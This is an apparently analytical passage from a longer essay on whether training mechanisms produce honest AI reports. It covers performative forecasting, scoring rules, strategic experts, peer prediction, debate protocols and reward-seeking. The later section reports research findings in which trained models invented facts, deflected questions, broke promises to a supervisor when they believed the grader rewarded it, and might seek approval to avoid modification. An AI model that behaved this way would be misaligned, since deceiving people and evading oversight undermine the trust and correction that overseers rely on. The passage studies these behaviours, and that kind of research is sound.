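If training takes the forecast's effect into account, it faces a different loss. Substituting 0.2 + 0.5*q* for the probability gives an expected loss of

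*(0.5q − 0.2)² + (0.2 + 0.5q)(0.8 − 0.5q) = 0.2 + 0.1q*.

The loss falls steadily as *q* falls, so the forecast moves to 0, where the true probability is 0.2 and the loss is 0.20. The forecaster accepts an error that adds 0.04 to its loss because announcing 0 also makes the event less uncertain, which lowers the loss by 0.08.

Perdomo and colleagues introduced the general framework in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They call a model performatively stable if no other model has lower loss on the data that its deployment produces, as with the forecast of 0.4. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss when each model is evaluated on the data that its own deployment produces, as with the forecast of 0. According to the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), neither property implies the other in general, and repeated retraining is guaranteed to find a stable model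 only if the loss and the data's response to the model satisfy regularity conditions. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) uses the same retraining procedure to look for stable neural classifiers.

Much of this literature is about achieving low loss, not honesty. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) points out that stable models can be far from optimal and develops methods to minimize the loss directly. In the example, such a method would replace an accurate forecast of 0.4 with an inaccurate forecast of 0. This may be right for a designer who cares about the loss, but not for one who wants to know how likely the event is.

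### Which training procedure leads where

Oesterheld and colleagues consider a forecast honest if it matches what the forecaster believes after making it. In the example, the honest forecast is 0.4.

In ordinary supervised training, the outcome is given as data, and the gradient measures only how the score would change if the forecast changed and the outcome stayed the same. Programmers call this a stop-gradient because the calculation leaves out the forecast's influence on the outcome. *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, by Treutlein and Hudson, analyzes this case, and its material became an appendix to the paper by Oesterheld and colleagues. The appendix proves that gradient training with a stop-gradient converges to a self-confirming forecast from nearby starting points if the forecast's influence on the outcome and the training steps are both small enough.

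Policy gradient, by contrast, compares the scores that different forecasts received. These scores reflect each forecast's effect on the outcome, so policy gradient moves toward the performative optimum. A learner that tries forecasts at random and keeps the one with the best average score also moves toward it.

Either the honest forecast of 0.4 or a forecast of 0 can have lower regret, depending on whether regret accounts for how a different forecast might have changed the outcomes. A forecaster that always announces 0 sees the event in 20% of rounds and loses 0.20 per round. If the outcomes are held fixed, a forecast of 0.2 would have lost 0.16, so the forecaster's regret is 0.04 per round. If the outcomes are recalculated for each alternative forecast, the honest forecaster is the one with regret, because it loses 0.24 per round and announcing 0 would have lost only 0.20.

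For the version with fixed outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that average regret vanishes exactly when the forecasts become accurate on average. Regret here is measured against a forecaster that knows the true probability in every round but can't influence it. Leaving out the forecast's influence on outcomes protects honesty, although the same kind of omission let a seller exploit buyers in the auctions described earlier, where regret ignored the effect of a bid on later terms.

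A stop-gradient doesn't remove every incentive to influence events. Suppose a developer trains several forecasters with stop-gradients and keeps the one with the lowest loss in use. A version that announces 0.2 loses 0.22 per round and beats the honest version, which loses 0.24. Oesterheld and colleagues describe this problem for automated searches over training settings. They also warn that a trained model may pursue a different objective in new situations. *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* adds that a forecaster may steer outcomes to find a self-confirming forecast.

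### More than one self-confirming forecast

Even honest forecasts can have very different consequences. In an example by Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's forecast *q* of a bank run makes the probability of one

*q − 1.5(q − 0.1)(q − 0.6)(q − 0.9)*.

The self-confirming forecasts are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Retraining ends at 0.1 if it starts below 0.6 and at 0.9 if it starts above 0.6. These two ranges of starting points are called the basins of attraction of 0.1 and 0.9. The initial forecast therefore determines whether the bank has a 10% or a 90% chance of a run, although the newspaper is accurate in both cases.

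A forecaster that takes its influence into account does worse still in this example. Under the quadratic rule, it minimizes its expected loss, at 0.054, by announcing that a run is certain, which makes the probability of a run about 95%. Announcing that there will be no run would make that probability only 8%, but the expected loss would be higher, at 0.081, because the rule rewards predictable outcomes whether or not they are good.

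### Better scoring rules

Under the quadratic rule, let *r* be the rate at which the event's probability rises with the forecast. At an honest forecast *q*, the slope of the loss, including the forecast's influence, is

*r · (1 − 2q)*.

An honest forecast can therefore minimize this loss inside the range only if it is exactly 0.5 or has no influence on the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a similar result for any smooth, strictly proper rule. If the outcome's response to the forecast is drawn at random from a sufficiently spread-out distribution of smooth functions, an optimal forecast inside the range has zero probability of being honest. They also prove that every strictly proper rule fails for some response in which the forecast's influence is so weak that only one forecast is self-confirming.

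In the worked case, the logarithmic rule avoids the extreme forecast of 0, because the loss would be infinite if the event happened. But a forecaster that minimizes its expected logarithmic loss still announces about 0.18 when the true probability is 0.29.

Oesterheld and colleagues tested how large such errors usually are by generating random linear responses with five possible outcomes and calculating the optimal forecasts under the quadratic rule. In the 948 cases that finished, the average distance between forecast and truth (the square root of the summed squared errors over the five outcomes) was 0.10, and a quarter of the distances were above 0.138. These are toy models, so the figures only indicate that large errors don't require unusual examples.

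For events with two outcomes, a designer who knows a limit on how strongly the forecast can influence the outcome can make the forecast's error as small as desired. Oesterheld and colleagues use a scoring rule in which the slope of *G* is exp(*Kq*). If the forecast's influence is *r*, the optimal forecast differs from the true probability by *r*/*K*. In the worked case, with *K* = 50, the forecaster announces 0.42 and the true probability is 0.41.

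The stakes become very uneven, however. With *K* = 50, a small misreport lowers the expected score about 4,000 times as much when the true probability is 2/3 as when it is 1/2. A learner trained on such a rule would get almost no correction near 1/2. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any equally accurate rule must have stakes that vary exponentially. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small, so the designer has to change the training procedure or limit the forecast's influence.

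Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, adds audits to a model of two-outcome forecasts. He also finds that strictly proper rules fail to deter manipulation, and constructs a simple class of rules that does. Prediction markets are another possible solution. Oesterheld and colleagues show that if each trader has little weight in the market, the equilibrium forecast is close to self-confirming, because no single trader can change the outcome much.

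### Forecasters competing for influence

A forecaster may also care about its influence over someone else's predictions. In this setting the *aggregator* does the learning. It combines reports from several experts and gives more weight to those who have predicted well. The experts know this and choose their reports to gain weight.

Roughgarden and Schrijvers (2017), in *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts*, study aggregators that multiply an expert's weight after each event by some positive function of its forecast and the outcome. They prove that honest reporting maximizes an expert's expected weight exactly when that function is a proper scoring rule. Standard weight updates satisfy this if they use the quadratic loss, but not if they use the absolute loss |*p* − *y*|, where *p* is the report and *y* the outcome. With learning rate *η* and belief *b*, each unit increase in the report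 then changes the expected weight factor by

*η(2b − 1)*.

This doesn't depend on the report, so the expert rounds its belief to 0 or 1. Suppose one expert gives an event a 49% chance and another is certain it will happen. Together their beliefs clearly favour the event, but the first expert reports 0 and the second reports 1, so the aggregator receives a tie.

Rounding can make the aggregator's predictions much worse. Suppose one expert always reports 0, another always reports 1, and the aggregator is wrong in all *T* rounds. One of the experts is wrong in at most half of the rounds. If its belief was close to 0.5 in those rounds and close to its report in the rest, its true loss is only about *T*/4. The aggregator's loss is then about four times the best expert's true loss. With honest experts, a deterministic aggregator can keep this ratio close to 2.

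Proper weight updates help, but they don't restore the original guarantee. Roughgarden and Schrijvers designed an update that keeps the ratio to at most 2 + √2, or about 3.4, in the long run. They also proved that no deterministic aggregator that gives experts an incentive to report honestly can achieve a ratio of 2. A proper rule gives more weight to an expert who always says 0.5 than to one who alternates between confidently right and confidently wrong, although their absolute losses are equal. An adversary can use this to mislead the aggregator. Randomizing the aggregator's predictions can lower the ratio to 2.62, but under mild conditions average regret still can't vanish.

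These results apply when the aggregator is evaluated by absolute loss and experts care about their raw weight. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020), in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning*, argue that experts care about their *share* of the total weight, since doubling every weight changes nobody's influence. If so, multiplicative updates with a quadratic loss no longer reward honesty either.

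Suppose ten experts start with equal weights and the learning rate is 0.3. Nine of them report 0, and the tenth believes that the event has a 50% chance. If the event happens, the other nine lose a lot of weight, so each unit of the tenth expert's weight makes up a larger share of the total. The tenth expert therefore maximizes its expected share by reporting about 0.57. This raises its expected share only from 11.06% to 11.08%, but it puts the report 0.07 above the expert's true belief.

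Freeman and colleagues solve this by treating the shares as money. Each expert bets a fraction *η* of its share in every round, and its new share is

*old share × (1 − η · (own loss − average loss))*,

where the average is weighted by the shares. The shares still add up to 1, so the aggregator doesn't need to rescale them. An expert's new share is a linear, decreasing function of its own loss, so a proper loss makes honesty optimal whatever the others report. Total regret is at most 2√(*T* ln *K*) for *K* experts, or about 0.03 per round with ten experts and 10,000 rounds. This is of the same order as the best possible guarantee for general losses without any incentive requirement. *No-Regret Online Prediction with Strategic Experts* (2023) extends the method to aggregators that choose several experts at once.

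Freeman and colleagues tested their method on forecasts of 267 American football games from a FiveThirtyEight contest. The method had almost the same regret as ordinary multiplicative updates. Because the test holds the forecasts fixed, it measures how much the incentives for honesty increase the aggregator's regret, but not whether people would respond to them.

Requiring truthfulness may add more regret when the aggregator receives only the forecast of the expert it selects. The regret bound then grows like *T*^(2/3) instead of √*T*. Freeman and colleagues asked whether a better analysis could close this gap, and *On the price of exact truthfulness in incentive-compatible online learning* (2024) gives a lower bound on the regret of their algorithm.

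### Experts who plan ahead

Under Freeman and colleagues' method, an expert who cares about its share in all later rounds can still gain slightly by lying. They proposed an alternative based on lotteries that keeps such experts honest, but couldn't prove that its regret vanishes. *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts* (Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi, 2025) gives a version with a proof that its regret vanishes.

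Before each prediction, their aggregator picks an expert at random for every past round and gives that expert a penalty point with probability 1/2 plus a quarter of the expert's loss in that round. It then follows the expert with the fewest points. An honest forecast minimizes an expert's chance of getting a point for that round, and so maximizes the expert's chance of being selected in every future round. The proof assumes that each expert believes the rounds are independent. Total regret over *T* rounds with *N* experts is on the order of √(*TN*), up to a logarithmic factor. This grows faster with the number of experts than regret under the betting method, and Komiyama and colleagues suspect the faster growth is unavoidable.

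All of these aggregators rely on experts who work out their best report. If the experts are learning algorithms, the size of the incentive matters, as it did in auctions. Under the betting method with ten equal experts and 10,000 rounds, *η* is about 0.015, and an expert that misreports by 0.2 loses about 0.00005 of its share per round, or about 0.5 in total over the game. A multiplicative-weights expert with a learning rate of 0.02 would end up only about 1% more likely to choose the honest report than the false one.

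## What gradient training selects when honesty is the best response

A multiplicative-weights learner updates its estimate of every action after every round, including the actions it didn't take. A neural network trained by policy gradient learns only from the outputs it samples, and each update changes weights that also affect its other outputs. These differences matter most when the model is rarely honest at the start of training.

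### The same incentive at two speeds

Suppose a model can answer a question honestly or dishonestly, and honesty pays Δ more on average. Let *x* be its probability of answering honestly. With a small learning rate, multiplicative weights follows the replicator dynamics, a model of learning in which a strategy's share grows in proportion to its payoff advantage over the average. Honesty beats the average by (1 − *x*)Δ, so

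*dx/dt = x(1 − x)Δ*.

In the simplest version of policy gradient, the model has one adjustable number for each answer, called a logit, and the odds of honesty depend on the gap between the two logits. Raising the honest logit slightly increases the average reward at a rate of *x*(1 − *x*)Δ, and raising the other one decreases it at the same rate. Gradient ascent therefore widens the gap at a rate of 2*x*(1 − *x*)Δ. Since *x* changes by *x*(1 − *x*) for each unit of the gap,

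*dx/dt = 2x²(1 − x)²Δ*.

Both equations push *x* towards 1 from any starting point between 0 and 1. But when *x* is 0.001, policy gradient moves about 500 times more slowly. Under the replicator dynamics, the logarithm of the odds rises by Δ per unit of time, so reaching *x* = 0.5 from a starting value *x₀* takes ln((1 − *x₀*)/*x₀*)/Δ. Policy gradient takes

*[1/x₀ − 1/(1 − x₀) + 2 ln((1 − x₀)/x₀)] / 2Δ*.

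With Δ = 0.1, the times are:

| Starting chance of honesty | Replicator dynamics | Policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 66 |
| 1% | 46 | 541 |
| 0.1% | 69 | 5,064 |
| 0.01% | 92 | 50,087 |

With a learning rate of 0.1, one unit of time is ten updates. A model that starts out honest 0.1% of the time and trains for 1,000 units of time would almost always be honest under the replicator dynamics, but only 0.125% of the time under policy gradient. Strict incentive compatibility ensures that Δ is positive, but it doesn't affect the starting value of *x*.

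The delay comes partly from the training method. Natural policy gradient, which scales each step by how much it changes the model's output probabilities, follows the replicator equation. A developer can also raise the initial chance of honesty by first training the model on examples of honest answers. Raising it from 0.1% to 10% cuts the policy-gradient time from about 5,060 units to 66.

Developers often also penalize a model for moving away from its original behaviour, which changes the policy that training ends at as well as how fast it gets there. If the penalty is *β* times the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far two probability distributions differ, the best policy multiplies the original odds of honesty by exp(Δ/*β*). With *β* = 0.05 and a 0.1% starting chance, the fully trained model is honest only 0.7% of the time. Honesty is still the best response under the mechanism's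 payments, but training now maximizes those payments minus the penalty.

### Answers the model doesn't sample

The equations above use the exact average reward of each answer, but in practice training has to estimate it. REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, maximizes the average reward over questions and over responses sampled from the model (*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, 2025). After sampling a response, it makes that response more likely in proportion to its reward.

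For example, suppose an honest answer receives a reward of 1 and a dishonest one 0.9, with *x* = 0.001 and learning rate *η*. An honest sample raises the logarithm of the odds of honesty by about 2*η*, and a dishonest sample lowers it by about 0.0018*η*. A typical batch of 1,000 samples contains one honest answer and raises the logarithm by about 0.2*η* overall. But about 37% of such batches contain no honest answer, and those batches make the model less honest even though honest answers receive the higher reward.

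Most implementations subtract the average reward first, which removes nearly all of this unwanted drift. A batch without honest answers then has almost no effect. If every sampled answer earns zero, the update is zero, and the model doesn't improve until it happens to sample a better answer.

This problem doesn't arise in Feng and colleagues' auction theorem because bidders bid at random in the first phase. A language model can't try every possible answer, so a developer who wants honest answers to have a chance of being rewarded has to make sure that the model produces some.

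### Honesty that takes two steps

Honest reporting often requires two habits, and neither pays without the other. A grader has to read the essay and then report its impression. In the earlier example with correlated agreement and an honest peer, reading costs 0.05 and an honest report earns 0.3. If the grader reads with probability *r* and, having read, reports its impression with probability *h* and a constant otherwise, its average payoff is

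*r(0.3h − 0.05)*.

The best policy is to always read and report honestly, for a payoff of 0.25. But reading increases the payoff only if *h* is above 1/6. Below that, training makes graders read less often, while slowly making them more honest when they do read.

The outcome depends on which happens faster. Suppose the grader starts by reading half of the essays. If *h* starts at 5%, the policy-gradient equations imply that reading falls to 31% and then recovers, and the grader ends up honest. If *h* starts at 1%, reading falls to about four in a million. Recovering from there takes more than half a million units of time, so any realistic training run would end with a grader that doesn't read.

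The exact equations eventually lead to honesty, so this isn't a true local optimum. Real networks can also have true local optima, because one set of weights handles many questions and improving one answer may worsen others.

### Copies that change together

According to Garrido-Merchán, treating the other agents as part of the environment is correct if their behaviour is fixed, but not in a training run where all the agents are learning. Language-model training can complicate this further by having copies of one model play several roles. For example, *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies peer prediction to four copies of an eight-billion-parameter model, one of which has instructions to deceive.

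An equilibrium guarantee covers the case where one participant changes its strategy and the rest don't. If all the graders share weights and train together, this case never arises, because each update changes every copy. Random sampling still lets training compare one copy's answers with the others', but a changed policy never plays against the old one.

Under the crude scheme that rewards graders for agreeing, if one grader switches from honesty to calling every essay good while the others stay honest, its average reward falls from 0.82 to 0.5. But if a developer chooses between trained versions by their average reward, a version whose copies all make this switch gets 1 and is selected. Even without such a comparison, training favors answering "good" without reading the essay once the shared model does this more than 39% of the time.

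Correlated agreement removes the reward for constant reports, but it can still reward copies of a model for judging by the same irrelevant feature, such as an essay's length. If half the essays are long, two graders who judge by length always agree on the same essay and agree half the time on different essays. Each earns 0.5, compared with 0.3 for two graders who judge quality honestly. A grader that switched to length while the others judged quality would earn nothing, but copies with shared weights switch together. Judging by length earns more than judging quality once the model uses length for more than 37.5% of its judgments.

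### Reports without a fixed belief

It isn't clear that graders who judge by length are lying. Mechanism design takes each participant's private information as given and defines an honest report as one that matches it. Qiu and colleagues likewise assume that each model has a "personal answer" and define honesty as reporting it unchanged.

In a neural network, the same weights determine both the private answer and the report, and training can change either. A grader that learns to judge by length may report its judgment faithfully, but the judgment is no longer about quality. The theorem compares different ways of reporting the same private answers, so it doesn't cover training that changes those answers.

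This gap does less harm when the score depends on a verified outcome. Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster that changes its belief to improve its expected score has to make that belief more accurate, as long as the forecast doesn't influence the event. Peer prediction has no such link to the truth, because it scores each grader against another grader's report.

### Why a truth-inducing reward might still work

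None of these gaps shows that gradient training usually fails. Qiu and colleagues argue that incentive compatibility gives "local optimality of honest policies" when the payments are used as a training signal. They add that models trained on these scores have an incentive to converge on honest and informative answers.

A small departure from honesty lowers the expected reward, so the gradient points back towards honesty, even if the model doesn't understand the mechanism or aim for a high score. Qiu and colleagues also prove that, if all participants and experts share the same prior beliefs, no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher expected payoff than the honest one. Both points give a developer who starts with a mostly honest model reason for optimism.

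Their mechanism asks an "expert" model to predict one participant's answer, first without and then with another participant's answer as a reference. If *A_s* is the reference answer and *A_t* the answer to predict, the participant that supplied the reference earns

*log P(A_t | A_s) − log P(A_t)*.

An informative answer should make the other answers easier to predict. Qiu and colleagues also relax the assumption of shared beliefs, but this requires a large population. Suppose there are four possible answers, the two constants that limit how much the beliefs can vary add up to 2, and the designer wants honesty to be within 0.1 of a best response with 95% probability. The theorem then requires about 1,500 participants and as many experts. The training experiment used four participants and one expert, so the theorem doesn't cover it, though the bound may be very loose.

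The training data also don't measure the incentive that the theorem describes. The theorem compares a participant's score with what *the same participant* would have earned by answering differently. Qiu and colleagues instead rank answers from *different* participants and train the model to prefer the highest-scoring answer over the lowest-scoring one. The two comparisons can give different results. If the expert's probabilities are consistent with each other, Bayes' rule implies that any two answers help to predict each other by the same amount. With only one honest and one deceptive participant, both would then get equal scores for predicting each other, no matter how much either could gain by changing its answer.

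In Qiu and colleagues' experiments with groups of four, deceptive participants outscored honest ones when they made up at least half of the group and the expert had seven billion parameters. With a much smaller expert, switching from deception to honesty raised a participant's own score on the whole, even when most of the others were deceptive. But direct comparisons between participants gave mixed results when three of the four were deceptive. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems don't rule out collusion.

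### Debate and the equilibrium it assumes

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) also relies on training to reach an equilibrium, but it gives more detail about which equilibrium and how training reaches it. In AI debate, two models argue about an answer and a human checks only a small part of the argument.

Earlier versions of debate had a weakness. Suppose a debater falsely claims that a very large number is prime. It can divide the possible factors into ten ranges and claim that none of them contains a factor. Its opponent can run a quick test showing that the number isn't prime, so it knows at least one of the ten claims is false. But finding a false one means factoring the number, which may be practically impossible.

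In the new protocol, a *prover* breaks its argument into smaller claims, and an *estimator* assigns a probability to each. The prover then picks a claim and challenges its probability as too high or too low. The process repeats on smaller and smaller claims until a human judges the last one. If one of ten claims is false and neither model can identify it, the estimator can give each a 10% chance of being false, and the prover gains little by challenging any of them.

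The guarantee applies at an approximate Stackelberg equilibrium, with the prover committing to a strategy first and the estimator responding. It requires that the prover can answer every smaller claim and that the argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the probabilities of these claims can't have a large effect on the conclusion. The July 2026 version corrects an error in how an earlier version defined stability. If *ρ* is the largest factor by which errors can grow at each level, and the debate has *d* levels, the prover answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5*ε* when both players are within less than

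*ε / ρ^(d+1)*

of their best payoffs.

This tolerance can be very small. With *ρ* = 4, three levels and *ε* = 0.02, the theorem guarantees 90% accuracy only if each player is within about 0.00008 of its best payoff. A prover that is always right is guaranteed a payoff only about 1/256, or 0.004, above the limit that a good estimator can impose on a prover that is always wrong. If the actual advantage of honesty is that small and the prover starts out honest 0.1% of the time, plain policy gradient needs about 130,000 units of time to make it honest half the time. Scaling up the rewards would also scale up the noise. If payoffs have a standard deviation of 0.5 across debates, the standard error of the average payoff shrinks to the size of this advantage only after about 16,000 debates.

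Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that developers can train the debaters with "standard methods that converge to Stackelberg equilibria", but they don't prove that training large neural networks converges this way. They recommend several updates to the estimator for each update to the prover, so that the prover always faces something close to a best response. This addresses both players changing at once, but not a prover that rarely tries honest arguments.

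The proof uses gradient descent to construct a good estimator for any fixed prover, but this requires comparing the estimator's probabilities with the correct answers, which a developer wouldn't have for hard questions. The proof therefore shows that a good estimator of limited size exists, but not that training on debate rewards would find it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking the prover's average payoff to see whether training has succeeded. That check also depends on the estimator, because a weak one could let a dishonest prover earn a high payoff.

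### Reward as a cause and reward as a goal

Even if training produces honest answers, the model may not be honest *because* honesty earns more reward. Some alignment researchers argue that trained models don't pursue reward. In policy gradient methods, reward determines the size and direction of each update. The update strengthens whatever computations led to a rewarded output, and these may not involve reasoning about reward.

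On this view, selecting for reward also selects for everything that reliably accompanies it. A grader may earn high scores because it has a habit of reporting what it finds, because it imitates the other graders, or because it works out what the scoring system rewards. If all three lead to the same answers in training, they earn the same reward. Theorems that guarantee convergence to the highest-reward policy don't settle which one training produces, because they usually require the learner to keep trying every action, which a language model can't do.

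A model with a habit of honest reporting may keep reporting honestly when nobody is scoring its answers, whereas a model that seeks reward has no reason to. But a habit may fail to adjust when a designer changes the payments, and the usual argument for incentive compatibility assumes that participants respond to payments.

The post *when is reward ever the optimization target* reports an objection from the writer Gwern, who claims that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do make reward the target, and it asks for proofs or experiments. Another objection is specific to language models, which learn about rewards and graders from text before reinforcement learning begins. They can therefore reason about what a grader will reward from the start, and training can strengthen that reasoning if it leads to higher scores. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that anyone who finds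 reward-seeking plausible should also take seriously the possibility that a model might care about something closely related to reward.

### What trained models respond to

Recent experiments leave little doubt that rewards shape what models say. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained models from three families against reward models of matched accuracy. None of the reward models they compared checked facts, but one favoured confident, specific answers and another favoured signs of diligence. In 97% to 100% of tests, models trained on the first invented details about things that don't exist. Models trained on the second deflected factual questions in 67% to 98% of tests. These results support the idea that better rewards could produce more honest answers, but they don't show whether the models were pursuing reward or had acquired different habits.

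In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these explanations. They defined reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. They studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

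For each version, Højmark and colleagues made two copies and trained them on thousands of synthetic documents, with a different set for each copy. One set said that the grader rewards completing tasks and that OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other said that the grader rewards honesty and that the leadership prefers completing tasks. The documents described only what the grader rewards and what the leadership prefers, not how models behave, so that the copies couldn't imitate an example. The researchers then gave both copies coding tasks that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

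The early version broke its promise 40% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards task completion and 24% when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For the late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. Learning that the grader rewards task completion rather than honesty roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise in the early version and multiplied them by almost 70 in the late version.

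The late version is closer to the participant that mechanism design assumes, since its honesty depends heavily on what it believes will be rewarded. This is useful if the mechanism rewards honesty and the model knows it. But the same model may become dishonest if it concludes that a different grader is judging it. Højmark and colleagues warn that a reward-seeking model may generalize badly when oversight is absent or flawed.

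They checked their method on three models, each trained to please either the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. In a test on short Python tasks, the method identified the right target each time. Across 14 coding evaluations, o3 also moved towards the grader's supposed preferences on style as training went on, though the strength of the trend varied. Still, they limit their claims to the kinds of tasks they tested. The synthetic documents may also have influenced the models in other ways. Both copies of the early version broke fewer promises than before, perhaps because the documents drew attention to honesty in general.

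The results don't show that o3 valued reward for its own sake. In its account of the study, OpenAI explains that a model may instead seek the grader's approval to protect some other objective, for example by avoiding modification. The definition covers both cases. A model can also act on its beliefs about a grader without mentioning them in its reasoning, so reading that reasoning isn't a reliable test.

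Training can't easily remove reward-seeking either. A model that correctly predicts which answers the grader will reward gets the same reward as one that is honest for other reasons. Making the mechanism strictly incentive compatible increases the penalty for dishonest answers, but it can't distinguish between two models that give the same honest answers.

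## Simulations: where populations and reinforcement learners end up

Under some mechanisms, honesty pays only if enough other participants are already honest. Output agreement, the crude scheme that pays a grader 1 for matching a peer, works this way. Suppose two graders' impressions match 80% of the time and each impression is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Some graders report honestly and the rest always say 1. If a share *h* of the population is honest, the average payments are

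*honest: 0.8h + 0.5(1 − h) = 0.5 + 0.3h*

*always 1: 0.5h + (1 − h) = 1 − 0.5h*.

Honesty is a strict equilibrium here, but it earns more only when *h* is above 0.625. Under the replicator dynamics, a population that starts 63% honest therefore becomes entirely honest, while one that starts 62% honest ends up always saying 1.

The threshold changes if some graders always say 0. If 40% of graders are honest, 30% always say 1, and 30% always say 0, honest graders earn 0.62 and the others earn 0.5, so honesty spreads. If all the other graders always said 1, 40% would be too few. But for honesty to win from 40%, the two constant reports have to be almost equally common. If 36% of graders always say 1 and 24% always say 0, honesty still earns the most at first (0.62, against 0.56 and 0.44). "Always 0" then dies out, "always 1" gets more matches, and the whole population ends up saying 1. Honesty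 wins from about 26% of possible starting mixes of the three strategies.

### Graders in online courses

*Measuring Performance of Peer Prediction Mechanisms Using Replicator Dynamics* (Shnayder, Frongillo and Parkes, 2016) compares peer-prediction mechanisms by the size of honesty's basin of attraction. In one of the invented cases it starts with, half of the submissions are good, and graders see a 1 for 90% of the good ones and 60% of the bad ones. Honest graders match each other 67% of the time, but a grader who always says 1 matches an honest peer 75% of the time, so honesty isn't an equilibrium under output agreement, which rewards matching reports.

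Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser fix this with a proper scoring rule, which treats each report as a forecast of the peer's report and scores that forecast logarithmically. The designer must know how the graders' impressions are related. Honesty becomes a strict equilibrium, but in this case it scores only about 0.009 more than "always 1" when everyone else is honest. Honesty spreads against "always 1" only if at least about 82% of graders are already honest, and against "always 0" only if more than about 93% are.

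Another rule, by Jurca and Faltings, pays nothing when all the graders agree, so everyone always giving the same report is no longer an equilibrium. Shnayder and colleagues found that populations still moved to mixes in which almost everyone gives the same report. The rule does not exclude mixed equilibria this close to unanimity.

Mechanisms that compare reports across several tasks did much better. Under correlated agreement with two possible signals, populations converge to honesty from any starting mix that includes some honest graders. This fits the convergence theorem by Feng, Yu and Chen, who show that the learning rules it covers include a form of replicator dynamics.

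The logarithmic peer truth serum achieves the same only if many peers grade each submission. It scores a report by the logarithm of

*share of peers on this task who gave the same report / share of all graders who gave it*.

With few peers, the first share is noisy, which lowers its average logarithm because a logarithm falls more when the share drops than it rises when the share grows by the same amount. If the share is equally likely to be 0.6 or 1, the average logarithm is −0.26, compared with −0.22 for a steady share of 0.8. This noise affects honest graders but not graders who all report 1. Even with 16 peers per task, the population moved toward constant reports once enough graders used them.

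### When two grades are hard to tell apart

With three or more grades, graders can also earn more by being vague. In another invented case, graders often confuse grades 0 and 1 but can recognize a 2. The mechanism pays for agreement on the same task minus agreement across tasks, and counts only identical reports as agreement. Each grader earns about 0.18 if everyone is honest, but about 0.24 if everyone reports 0 for both of the lower grades. The population moved to the vaguer reports from almost every starting point.

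Correlated agreement avoids this by also counting a 0 and a 1 as agreement, because the two signals tend to occur together. Honest and vague graders then both earn 0.24. But the mechanism treats the reports 0 and 1 as interchangeable, so it gives graders no reason to distinguish them. Shnayder and colleagues broke such ties by subtracting a tiny amount from the payoffs of strategies that use the signal but misreport it. They argue that a grader who has already looked at the work will find it simplest to tell the truth. That may be right for students, but a learning algorithm does not favor the truth for being simpler, and without the deduction the replicator dynamics would leave the ratio of honest to vague graders unchanged. Ties cause the same problem in second-price auctions.

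To get more realistic cases, Shnayder and colleagues used 325,523 peer assessments on 104 questions from 17 online courses. Of these questions, 67 had three possible grades and the rest had two, four or five. For each question, they estimated how common each quality level was and which grades it tended to receive. They then ran the replicator dynamics from 100 random starting mixes for each question and mechanism, and counted how many runs ended in honest reporting.

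Correlated agreement and the logarithmic rule with unlimited peers had the most reliably large basins. The logarithmic rule did worse with three peers per submission, a typical number in online courses. Output agreement and the rule by Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser often led to uninformative reports. Results for the mechanism that counts only identical grades as agreement varied widely, because students confused some grades with others on many of the real questions.

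With three grades, the simulation allowed eight strategies, so the random starting mixes were on average only one-eighth honest. Fewer than 0.2% of them would have been more than 62.5% honest. A small basin of attraction for honesty therefore doesn't mean that a mostly honest class would become dishonest.

The simulation also left out flipping and other strategies that swap the names of the grades, so the basins measure whether graders become informative more than whether they become honest. Graders also could not gradually shift their standard for each grade. Frongillo and colleagues found that such shifts can remove honesty's basin entirely under output agreement. Shnayder and colleagues treated reading the submission as effortless, which favours honesty. They had to estimate their models from students' reports because nobody could observe what the students really thought.

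The replicator dynamics use average payments, while a real grader gets a noisy score for each report. Burrell and Schoenebeck (2021), in *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction*, simulated peer assessment with artificial agents and with real data. They tested whether scores were fair after the fact and whether mechanisms resisted strategic reports. Most mechanisms did poorly on fairness, and their theoretical robustness was a somewhat unreliable guide to their performance. Adding a realistic statistical model of the graders made some of them both fairer and more resistant to strategic reports.

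### Q-learning bidders

Most simulations of auctions use Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning method. A Q-learning bidder keeps an estimate *Q(b)* of its total future profit from making each bid *b* now. It usually makes the bid with the highest estimate, and sometimes tries a random one. After each auction it updates the bid it made:

*new Q(b) = (1 − α) · Q(b) + α · (profit + γ · max Q)*.

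Here *α* is the learning rate, *γ* is the weight on future profit, and *max Q* is the highest estimate for any bid.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022) simulated two such bidders who both value the item at 1. They could bid from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, so 0.95 was the closest they could get to an honest bid. In 1,000 runs of a million auctions each, second-price auctions ended with bids of 0.95, while average revenue in first-price auctions was only 0.24. With rational bidders and a single auction, revenue would be about 0.95 in both formats.

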